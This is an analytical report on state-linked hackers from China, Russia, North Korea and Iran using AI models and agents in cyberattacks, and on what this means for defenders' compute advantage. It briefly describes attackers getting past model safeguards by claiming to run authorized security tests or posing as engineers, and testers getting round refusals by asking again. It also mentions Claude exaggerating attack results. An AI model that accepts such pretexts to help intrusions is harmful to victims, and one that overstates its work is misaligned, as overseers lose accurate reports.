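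The group probably chose Claude about as much for its mature coding tools as for the model's quality. Claude Code could already run commands, read the output and decide what to do next, so most of the group's own programming connected it to standard hacking tools. A group able to write that framework could presumably have built an agent around a Chinese model too, but that would have taken longer. Claude's coding tools are less of an advantage now because anyone can download open attack frameworks, such as PentAGI, that do much of the same work.

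A wish to hide Chinese involvement is the least convincing explanation for the attackers' choice of Claude. An American model might make that involvement less obvious to a victim, but using one gave an American company a record of the operation, which the attackers would have avoided by running a Chinese model on Chinese chips.

Finally, the group may just have found Claude convenient. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda networks that used ChatGPT to write social media posts against American data centers and tariffs. OpenAI blocks users in China, so the networks had to hide their location. Chinese models could surely have written these short posts, so the networks probably didn't choose ChatGPT for its quality. OpenAI could not tell why they chose it, and had reported in February that China's strategy for such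 operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models.

One of the two networks was probably run by a private company with provincial governments as clients. Its staff may have used the tool they knew, regardless of national strategy. Similarly, the hacking team behind the Claude campaign may have picked the model without anyone in Beijing weighing the risk. Model quality and good tools are still the most likely reasons for choosing Claude for a campaign this ambitious. Both reasons become weaker as Chinese models and open attack frameworks improve.

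### An attacker on the defenders' own compute

The majority argument treats the attacker's compute and the defenders' compute as separate. In this case, the attacker's AI ran on chips that an American company was using. In the inequality, C_a was a small part of C_d, and q_a equaled q_d because both sides could use the same model. Until Anthropic noticed the campaign, the defenders' huge total compute did not protect the victims, and part of it ran the attack. Once Anthropic noticed, it could cut off the group's access to Claude entirely.

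Anthropic could stop the group because the group depended on it. Anthropic didn't need a majority of the world's compute to do this, and could have done it with 1%, so long as the group had no good alternative.

The group's dependence on Claude also let Anthropic see its work on all 30 targets, including those the group had not yet broken into. A company under attack can see only its own network, and often misses the intruder even there. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organizations and informing the authorities. Claude had also documented each stage of the attacks for the group, which presumably helped the investigators.

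Anthropic then improved its automated filters for detecting hacking and began working on ways to catch autonomous attacks earlier. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data, so some of Anthropic's compute went to defense.

But ten days is a long time when an agent can empty a database in two to six hours. Anthropic did not publish the date the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran unnoticed. Closing an account doesn't remove a back door from a victim's network or recover stolen data, so organizations that the group had already broken into benefited more from the warning than from the ban.

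Attackers are also finding it easier to keep operating after a ban. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one Chinese group that tried to automate creating paid accounts and another that pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Losing one account does little to disrupt such a group. Closing accounts therefore works best against attackers who have not prepared for it, and a state-backed group has the time and staff to prepare.

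### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft found

Other companies have mostly reported less ambitious uses of AI by state hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) came out a month before Anthropic's account, and Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) followed in March. The table compares their main findings with those of Google's May edition and Anthropic's 2026 report.

| Report | Hackers | Uses of AI | Effect, according to the company |
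|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Group apparently serving Chinese intelligence | Writing phishing emails, debugging malware | Small gains in efficiency, no new abilities |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Korean speakers, possibly North Korean | Developing malware, writing phishing emails | No new abilities |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | North Korean groups | Inventing job applicants, building fake company websites, writing malware | Faster and larger operations |
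| Google, May 2026 | Chinese groups | Looking for software flaws, building a network to hide the source of attacks | Faster development |
| Google, May 2026 | North Korean group APT45 | Sending thousands of prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits | A larger stock of working exploits |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russian espionage group | Nearly every stage of an attack | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data |

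Google reports that state-backed hackers from Iran, like those from China and North Korea, use AI at every stage of their operations.

OpenAI's Chinese case is very different from Anthropic's. The group targeted Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It asked ChatGPT for polite emails in several languages and for pieces of code, which it probably used elsewhere. OpenAI considered the hackers competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, then encrypted the traffic with a simple fixed key.

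The two companies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI looked for evidence that its models had given hackers abilities they couldn't get from public sources, and found none. The same test might have given the same result for the Claude campaign, which relied on familiar tools and methods and used Claude for labor. Anthropic also says that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI had changed the economics of attacks. The majority argument is about how much work each side can do, so it applies even to attackers with no new abilities, who can still overwhelm defenders by doing far more of the same work.

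Autonomous attacks like the one in Anthropic's report seem to have been rare at first. By March 2026, Microsoft had seen early experiments with AI agents but no use at scale, and thought that unreliability and operational risk were holding hackers back. Google was still describing productivity gains in February, but by May it wrote of "industrial-scale" use. It had also analyzed a suspected Chinese group that used open agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Later that year, Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) said that AI was helping attackers operate faster, at larger scale and more autonomously.

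None of these companies measured what the same hackers would have achieved without AI. They mostly count and describe uses, from which readers can infer little about damage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 67.3% of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to write malware, and only 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, used it to move through networks that hackers had already entered. The law firm adds that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated hackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. The most capable state hackers could therefore be missing from all of these reports.

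### The criticism and what came later

Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Security firms usually release technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can search their own networks for the same intruder. *Anthropic's AI attack story* points out that Anthropic released none. The complaint is fair because outsiders could not check the link to China or the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement a day after publishing it. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the attack's peak. Claude had actually made thousands in total, often several per second, so the original wording overstated the speed by a factor of several hundred or more.

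The group's tools were mostly open-source network scanners, password crackers and similar programs that any security tester might use. These also seemed too basic for an operation that Anthropic called "highly sophisticated", but the sophistication was in the framework that coordinated them. Anthropic thought the ordinary tools made the case more worrying, because less skilled groups could copy it.

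That prediction held up well. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. The Russian group in the table, whose activity matches public reporting on the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that they often oversaw the operations rather than carrying them out themselves.

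In the UK institute's trials, models have since broken into whole simulated networks without human help, which makes it more believable that a model carried out most of the 2025 campaign. Anthropic also published technical traces for several of its 2026 cases, which partly answers the complaint about evidence.

Anthropic's commercial interest is still a reason for caution. The company sells AI for security work, and its 2025 report advises security teams to try using AI for defense. The 2026 report appeared while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that fall, as WDBO noted. But announcing that spies used its product to break into government agencies is also bad publicity, and Google, which sells a rival model, has reported Chinese hackers using agents in a similar way. The evidence that such attacks happen is now strong, but the claim that the Chinese state had a role in the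 2025 campaign still rests mainly on Anthropic's word.

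## The 2026 attacks on Taiwan and the move to Chinese and open models

Anthropic could watch and stop the 2025 campaign because the hackers ran it on Anthropic's model. In 2026, security companies found suspected Chinese hackers relying partly on Chinese models, which no American company can switch off. The most ambitious attack of that summer, against Taiwan's government, used an unidentified model.

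### Four days in Taiwan

In early July 2026, a team of up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government networks. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lee's *Dark models* (2026). The Israeli security company Dream described the operation in August. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the hackers built their system from two free programs for running AI agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorized security test.

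The agents found some of their own leads. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes them following a link in the code of a government web portal to a guide to the government's shared login system. Dream thinks they did this without being told to. They also searched databases of known flaws for techniques that fit their targets. Later they scanned the government's IT suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, though scanning a network does not give an attacker access to it.

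Dream learned all this from an archive of nearly 1,400 of the hackers' working files, which it found online. These files are good evidence of what the agents tried but weaker evidence of what they achieved, since AI agents can exaggerate, as Claude did in 2025. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* points out that Dream claims in its summary that the hackers installed back doors, but describes in its detailed account how a login check blocked one of their tools. Dream also published no technical traces that would let others check its work.

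Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack, but not Dream's numbers. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the ministry said the attack came from overseas and combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. Its monitoring units noticed the attack in July, and a government institute began sending warnings on July 20. If Lee's dates are right, the agents' four days of activity had ended by then.

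The ministry mentioned manual work, which is a reason to doubt headlines about a "fully autonomous" attack. Dream itself called the attack "near-autonomous" and thought building the system had taken a lot of skilled tuning. People also had to choose the targets.

The ministry did not name China. The operators wrote in the Chinese used on the mainland and the targets would interest Beijing, but these facts don't show that the Chinese state directed the attack. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers used open-source models, but Hermes and OpenClaw are programs that connect to a model, and the model could have been American. The Taiwan attack is therefore poor evidence of a move to Chinese models.

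### DeepSeek in Chinese hacking groups

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hackers, has better evidence of such a move. It found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and write malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from August 2026, reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from the hackers' operations. One group used the Chinese model DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

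The scripts and logs are good evidence that these groups used DeepSeek. The doubling is harder to judge, because the story doesn't give the number of attacks or the period, and TeamT5 can see only some of the attacks. The groups may also have grown for other reasons. Taiwan's count of Chinese cyberattacks on its key infrastructure rose by only 6% in 2025, to 2.63 million a day, but a number that large must be mostly automated probes, and the count doesn't cover 2026.

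TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards against hacking. They also want Western models, but those take much more effort to trick. TeamT5 had not yet seen an attack that used Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run.

Kimi K3 had been out for less than six weeks, which is a simpler explanation than cost. A state-backed group could probably have afforded to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion internal numbers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100s, which would cost roughly $1,700 a day to rent at $2 an hour each. That price might deter a small contractor, but not a government.

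The security company Hunt.io found another campaign in June 2026 while tracking servers connected to a known piece of malware. The hackers had left a directory of 2,431 files open to the internet. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) lists break-ins at an Afghan government complaints system, a Thai government office and two Taiwanese companies. The hackers had also scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. Their notes were in simplified Chinese and their servers were in Hong Kong, but Hunt.io did not name a group.

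Logs from June 8 to 12 show that Claude Code ran the commands while DeepSeek's V4-Pro model did the reasoning. Claude Code is a program on the user's computer, and users can connect it to other companies' models. If the hackers did this, Anthropic's models may have done little or none of the work, and closing an Anthropic account would not have stopped the attack. But Hunt.io calls the setup a split between two models, so Claude may have done some of the work.

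Chinese hackers still use American models. TeamT5 also found a group that used Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company, after posing as an engineer running a security test. The groups seem to use whatever models work, and for many tasks those now include Chinese ones.

### What defenders lose without a provider

When hackers run a downloaded model on their own chips, no provider can see the attack, close accounts, warn the victims or publish a report. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that a developer who releases a model's weights gives up these options permanently.

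The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often remove easily. Hackers may not even need to remove it. AISI's testers got only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro and got past them by asking again. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

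Hackers can also use a Chinese model through its maker's service, where the maker could see the attack. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that this does little to help victims, because the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal use. That makes attacks with these models harder to trace and stop than attacks with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In Lee's words, AI could alter "who can 'see' the attacker." The Chinese authorities might learn of an attack that its victims never hear about.

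The behavior of one China-based hacker fits Lee's argument. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the hacker connected to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary that hid where the connection came from, but connected to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen directly. This is weak evidence because Anthropic and OpenAI block users in China, so the hacker would have needed an intermediary anyway.

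Outsiders know about these attacks largely because the hackers were careless. Dream and Hunt.io both found files that the hackers had left online. A more careful group would leave nothing to find, so the known cases probably understate how often hackers use Chinese and open models in attacks. They may also make such hackers look less competent than they are.

Victims can still detect an attack on their own networks, as Taiwan's monitoring units did in July, but identifying the attacker may get harder. Investigators often link attacks by their malware, and Uren's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware collection, which included seven families of remote access tools.

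The main change for the majority argument is that defenders can no longer cut off attackers by closing their accounts. They have to defend each target separately, so it matters much more whether they have compute at work on the right networks.

### How good the open models are

Hackers who avoid American models have to accept weaker ones. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how much weaker Kimi K3 was. The results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

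The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

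The second test used the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in either test.

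More compute can make up for the difference in the second test by allowing more attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of breaking in at least once. With a 70% chance per attempt, two are enough. An attacker with Kimi K3 would therefore need about 11 times as many attempts. A state could easily run that many, but a real defender would have many more chances to notice. The 10% figure is also very uncertain because it is based on one success in ten attempts. Kimi K3 never fully succeeded in the browser test, so nothing suggests that more attempts would help much there.

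The comparison makes the American models look somewhat more useful to hackers than they are, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which a hacker with an ordinary account can't do.

An attacker can afford many more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which fits antirez's argument that a model's intelligence eventually becomes the limit.

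Researchers often express the difference in quality as a lag, the time from a closed model's release until an open model that matches it is released. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The low end comes from short tasks and the high end from simulated networks. Lyptus Research got about 5.7 months from a separate set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

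AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to have come close. On September 30, Ahmed reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) that Anthropic said GLM-5.3 had reached that level. That would make the lag six months at most. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but an independent estimate is similar. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking.

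The lag could grow again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026), Ahmed writes that the gap in general ability could reach nine months, partly because of chip export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

### Is half a year long enough to patch?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before open models become good enough to find them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined.

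But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which turned eight of them into working attacks on unpatched copies. The model did the same with eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code.

Open models can now do this too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into attacks that need only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so even people who install every update immediately would have been exposed until the fixes arrived. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla usually keeps its bug reports private for several months to protect users who update late. This protects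 them much less if a model can work out the bug from the fix.

The lag in finding new flaws therefore does little to protect organizations that patch slowly. It may leave them worse off for a time, because defenders with the best models are publishing hundreds of fixes that attackers with weaker models can study. A network that takes a year to install updates will be exposed for most of that year, whether the lag is four months or nine.

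Many networks are much further behind than that. The Afghan complaints system in the Hunt.io case ran a 2019 version (5.8) of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. Woodward and Rogoyski observed in August 2026 that AI campaigns so far had exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Hackers don't need the best American model for targets like these. A weaker model is a bigger handicap against well-maintained networks, where an attacker has to find a new weakness.

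### Copying or stealing a better model

Chinese developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of better ones. Companies normally distill their own models, but American companies forbid rivals to distill theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so no single account needed to look very unusual.

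In September, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported a much larger number, 151 million training queries linked to Alibaba. American security agencies warned about Chinese distillation the same month, as Townsend described in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

Distillation weakens the majority argument because it turns the defenders' compute into better models for a rival. An American company was using the chips that answered those 16 million requests. But distillation may work less well for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse much of this work, which leaves few examples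 to copy. If so, safeguards against hackers also slow down rival developers, though GLM-5.3's progress suggests that the delay is short.

Stealing a model's weights would remove the lag and give the thief the best model available, without its safeguards or its provider's monitoring. Chinese hackers already target American AI technology. The security company CrowdStrike linked them to more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026).

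The leading American developers may not be able to keep such hackers out. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Level 3 is enough to stop criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

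The ratings came from two unnamed people, and the reviewers may have missed a lot. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic said that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems and that the company keeps some of its security measures secret. Those measures could make Anthropic more secure than its rating indicates, but reviewers without inside access can also miss weaknesses. Anthropic's reply did not include a higher rating of its own.

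Model theft would matter most to an attacker like China, which has plenty of compute for attacks but lacks the best American models. A stolen copy would lose its edge within months as newer models came out, but until then defenders would not have better models than the attacker.

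## Sanctioned attackers with little compute in North Korea, Russia and Iran

Unlike China, which has more compute than its hackers need, North Korea, Russia and Iran have very little. Sanctions and export controls keep advanced AI chips from all three, and none of them makes chips close to Nvidia's. But because they are states, no foreign police force can seize a server in Pyongyang or arrest a hacker in Moscow. They can also download a model or rent a server in a third country to get what they lack at home. Both facts weaken the majority argument, which ought otherwise to work well against attackers with so little compute.

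Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the AI chips in North Korea, Russia or Iran. By Epoch AI's figures, China and five big American companies hold more than three quarters of the world's compute, and most of the rest must belong to richer countries with legal access to chips. The security company Trend Micro describes Russia as making up for a shortage of hardware and North Korea as using "advanced compute access", which is too vague to turn into a number. It is equally unclear how chips reach these countries and how many do.

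Not knowing how much compute these states have matters less than it might. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them had 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If it put 1% of its compute into hacking, it would have 200 H100-equivalents at work. By the earlier rough estimate, that is enough for more than 50 runs a day of the kind that broke into the UK institute's hardest test network. The estimate assumes a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which none of the three can download. So even if a state had only 0.1% of the world's compute, the quality of its model would limit it more than the number of its chips.

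### North Korea's thefts

North Korea uses hacking to raise money. In 2025 its hackers stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency, 51% more than the year before, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). That was nearly 60% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide. Most of what the North Korean hackers stole came from one exchange, Bybit, which lost about $1.4 billion in February.

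TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion by October 30, more than in 2017 through 2025 combined. On or about October 29, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That equals 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025 (Lee 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). Without this theft, the 2026 total would be lower than the total for 2025.

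Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half the 2025 total. The theft also inflates Chainalysis's average loss per suspected North Korean attack, which rose from about $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for the year is close to TRM's, that average implies about 40 attacks, with the other 39 averaging about $27 million each. North Korea's results therefore depend on a few very large thefts, and a year without one would look like a decline.

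Within about two days, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible" for the Binance theft (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor, and had already blamed the same hackers for the Bybit theft.

There is no good evidence that AI played a part in the break-in. Binance first traced it to an engineer's compromised laptop and then found "additional points of breach", according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The attackers' tools destroyed themselves and many of their traces, so AI may have helped in ways that investigators can't see.

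Ordinary software can explain how quickly the money was laundered. The tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought scripts with human oversight were more likely than an AI agent.

The evidence of AI in other North Korean thefts is a little better. By April 2026, TRM's analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers were using AI tools. In September, Google reported that a North Korean group, UNC1069, was increasingly using AI throughout its operations to support cryptocurrency theft, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). But North Korea was already stealing billions before there was good evidence that its hackers used AI. It has long had skilled hackers because it selects children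 who are good at mathematics and science and gives them three to five years of specialized training.

The Binance theft matters to the majority argument because it shows that an attacker can sometimes do without compute altogether. More compute would have helped the defenders only if they had used it to monitor the right laptop or to stop the withdrawals within minutes.

### Freezing the money

The defenders did better after the theft, though compute had little to do with it. TRM Labs reports that they froze nearly $2.7 billion. Issuers of stablecoins, digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar, did most of the freezing, because the company that issues a coin can block it. The hackers still held another $2.4 billion in assets that nobody could block because they have no issuer. The remaining $1.3 billion or so falls into neither group.

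The FBI saw the thieves convert the stolen assets mainly into Ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. Similarly, hackers who expect to lose their accounts with closed-model providers can switch to an open-weight model, which they can download and run without an account.

The freezes may not have cost North Korea much. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately hands what it steals to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers bear the risk of a freeze. If that happened here, North Korea was paid before much of the money was frozen, although launderers who lose billions will presumably offer less next time.

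The United States also seems to have little further punishment to threaten. President Trump said after the theft that the government would talk to North Korea if it turned out to be responsible. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, and these have become easier to bear because it has earned an estimated $22 billion abroad since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee that the stolen money, closer ties to Moscow and renewed interest from Beijing give Kim Jong-un fewer reasons to compromise on his nuclear program. Making theft harder therefore looks more promising than threatening to punish it.

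### North Korean remote workers

North Koreans also take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their pay home. Fortune (2025) reports that some of them have used their inside access to cause large breaches.

The workers often borrow real people's identities. Recruiters look for helpers on freelance platforms such as Upwork. According to DL News, the helper usually lends a verified account, or lets the North Korean work under the helper's name, and keeps 20% of the earnings.

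Microsoft's March 2026 report said that North Korean groups were also using AI to invent job applicants and build fake company websites. Google expected North Korea to try to expand the scheme in 2026.

This work takes almost no compute. AISI paid about $1.19 to run DeepSeek V4-Pro for 100 million tokens, enough for 10,000 job applications of 10,000 tokens each. Generating tokens costs more than reading them, but even at 100 times that price the applications would cost about $120 in total. Catching just one of these applicants would save an employer more than that.

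The scheme still needs real people who will pass identity checks, because a model can't generate them. Police can't reach the worker in Pyongyang, but many of the helpers who lend their names live in countries where they can be arrested. Employers can also use checks that don't depend on who has more compute, such as meeting a new colleague in person.

### What the stolen money could buy

By early November, about $3 billion of the Binance money had been frozen, leaving at most $3.4 billion for the thieves and their launderers to divide. Outsiders don't know Pyongyang's share, so it is easier to work out what $1 billion would buy.

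At $2 an hour each, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year, which is twice the 1% of China's compute in the earlier example. Buying them would cost about the same as renting them for a year. If the $3.2 billion of servers missing from the Malaysian trade records held 180,000 H100-equivalents, each cost about $18,000, and $1 billion would buy about 56,000.

North Korea would struggle to use that many chips. They would need about 40 megawatts of steady power in a country with chronic electricity shortages. Smugglers would also have to bring in an eighth as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates were smuggled into all of China. Renting chips abroad through front companies would avoid both problems, but a provider or a foreign government could then switch them off. So to use this much compute, North Korea would have to give up some of the protection its border provides.

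A small purchase is much more practical. At the same price, the 35 or so H100s that Kimi K3 needs would cost around $620,000, about 0.02% of $3.4 billion, and would fit in one room. North Korea could have afforded them years ago from a single average theft, so it did not need the Binance money to buy them.

North Korea may well spend the money on things other than compute anyway. Analysts expect the money to help pay for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the modernization of the army. Spending on compute would compete with all of these, and North Korea's hackers are doing well without that spending.

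### Russia and LAMEHUG

Russian hackers used an early example of malware that queried an AI model while running. On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attached archive contained the malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. One version was disguised as an uncensored AI image generator.

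Once a victim opened it, LAMEHUG sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model ran on Hugging Face, a Western platform where developers share and run AI models. According to MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a public catalog of hacking methods, the model turned each request into a one-line Windows command, which LAMEHUG then ran on the victim's computer. The commands listed the machine's hardware, running programs and network connections. LAMEHUG also searched the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for text files, PDFs and Microsoft Office documents, and sent everything to servers the hackers controlled.

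CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links the operation with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services. The hackers used a Chinese model and a Western platform, and their collecting servers were legitimate machines they had broken into.

APT28 could have run Qwen2.5-Coder itself, so a lack of chips does not explain this arrangement. The model has 32 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up less than half of one H100's memory. Renting an H100 at $2 an hour would cost $48 a day, and Russia can certainly find one suitable chip.

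Avoiding detection was probably the better reason to use a popular AI platform. The malware ran on the victim's computer and had to reach a model over the internet. A request to such a platform looks harmless, but one to an unknown server might attract attention. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* describes many hackers using trusted cloud services to avoid detection. Leaving the commands out of the program may also have helped it get past antivirus software that looks for known instructions.

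The model added little else, since any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware. Using Hugging Face also gave the platform a chance to notice and block the requests, much as Anthropic blocked the group that used Claude. A block would have hurt APT28 less, because the group could have moved the same model to another host, while an attacker who loses access to Claude has to switch to a different, often worse, model.

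Russian hackers have also used AI to disguise their malware. Google found two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organizations, which it links to Russia. Both contain AI-generated code that does nothing useful. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, and CANFAIL includes model-written comments explaining that certain blocks are unused. This padding takes very little compute to produce and gives analysts more to read, although the comments in CANFAIL probably save them some time.

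The most ambitious known Russian operation, the espionage campaign in Anthropic's September 2026 report, used an American model, Claude, at nearly every stage. A year earlier, the LAMEHUG malware had used a small Chinese model to generate single commands. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that hackers use open models for easy work and still want the best closed models for hard work. Being in Russia protects hackers less when they use closed models, because the models run on chips in another country and the provider can end the operation.

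When the hackers do use their own machines at home, they are almost entirely out of reach of foreign authorities. So are criminal gangs in Russia, as long as the Russian authorities leave them alone.

### Iran's use of AI to write to its targets

The documented Iranian uses are simpler. APT42, a government-backed group, used AI in late 2025 to look for its targets' official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google's September 2026 report again described APT42 using AI, including Google's Gemini models, to find addresses. The group also used AI to research people from public sources and to translate messages into local languages so that targets would be more likely to trust them.

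Chinese groups seem to have moved further toward AI agents than North Korean or Iranian ones. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Record in February 2026 that North Korea and Iran had adopted AI early to deceive people more effectively, while Chinese groups were developing various uses for agents. He also warned that such comparisons are difficult. Google can see what APT42 does with Gemini, but a group that uses Gemini for translation might do its more sensitive work on its own model.

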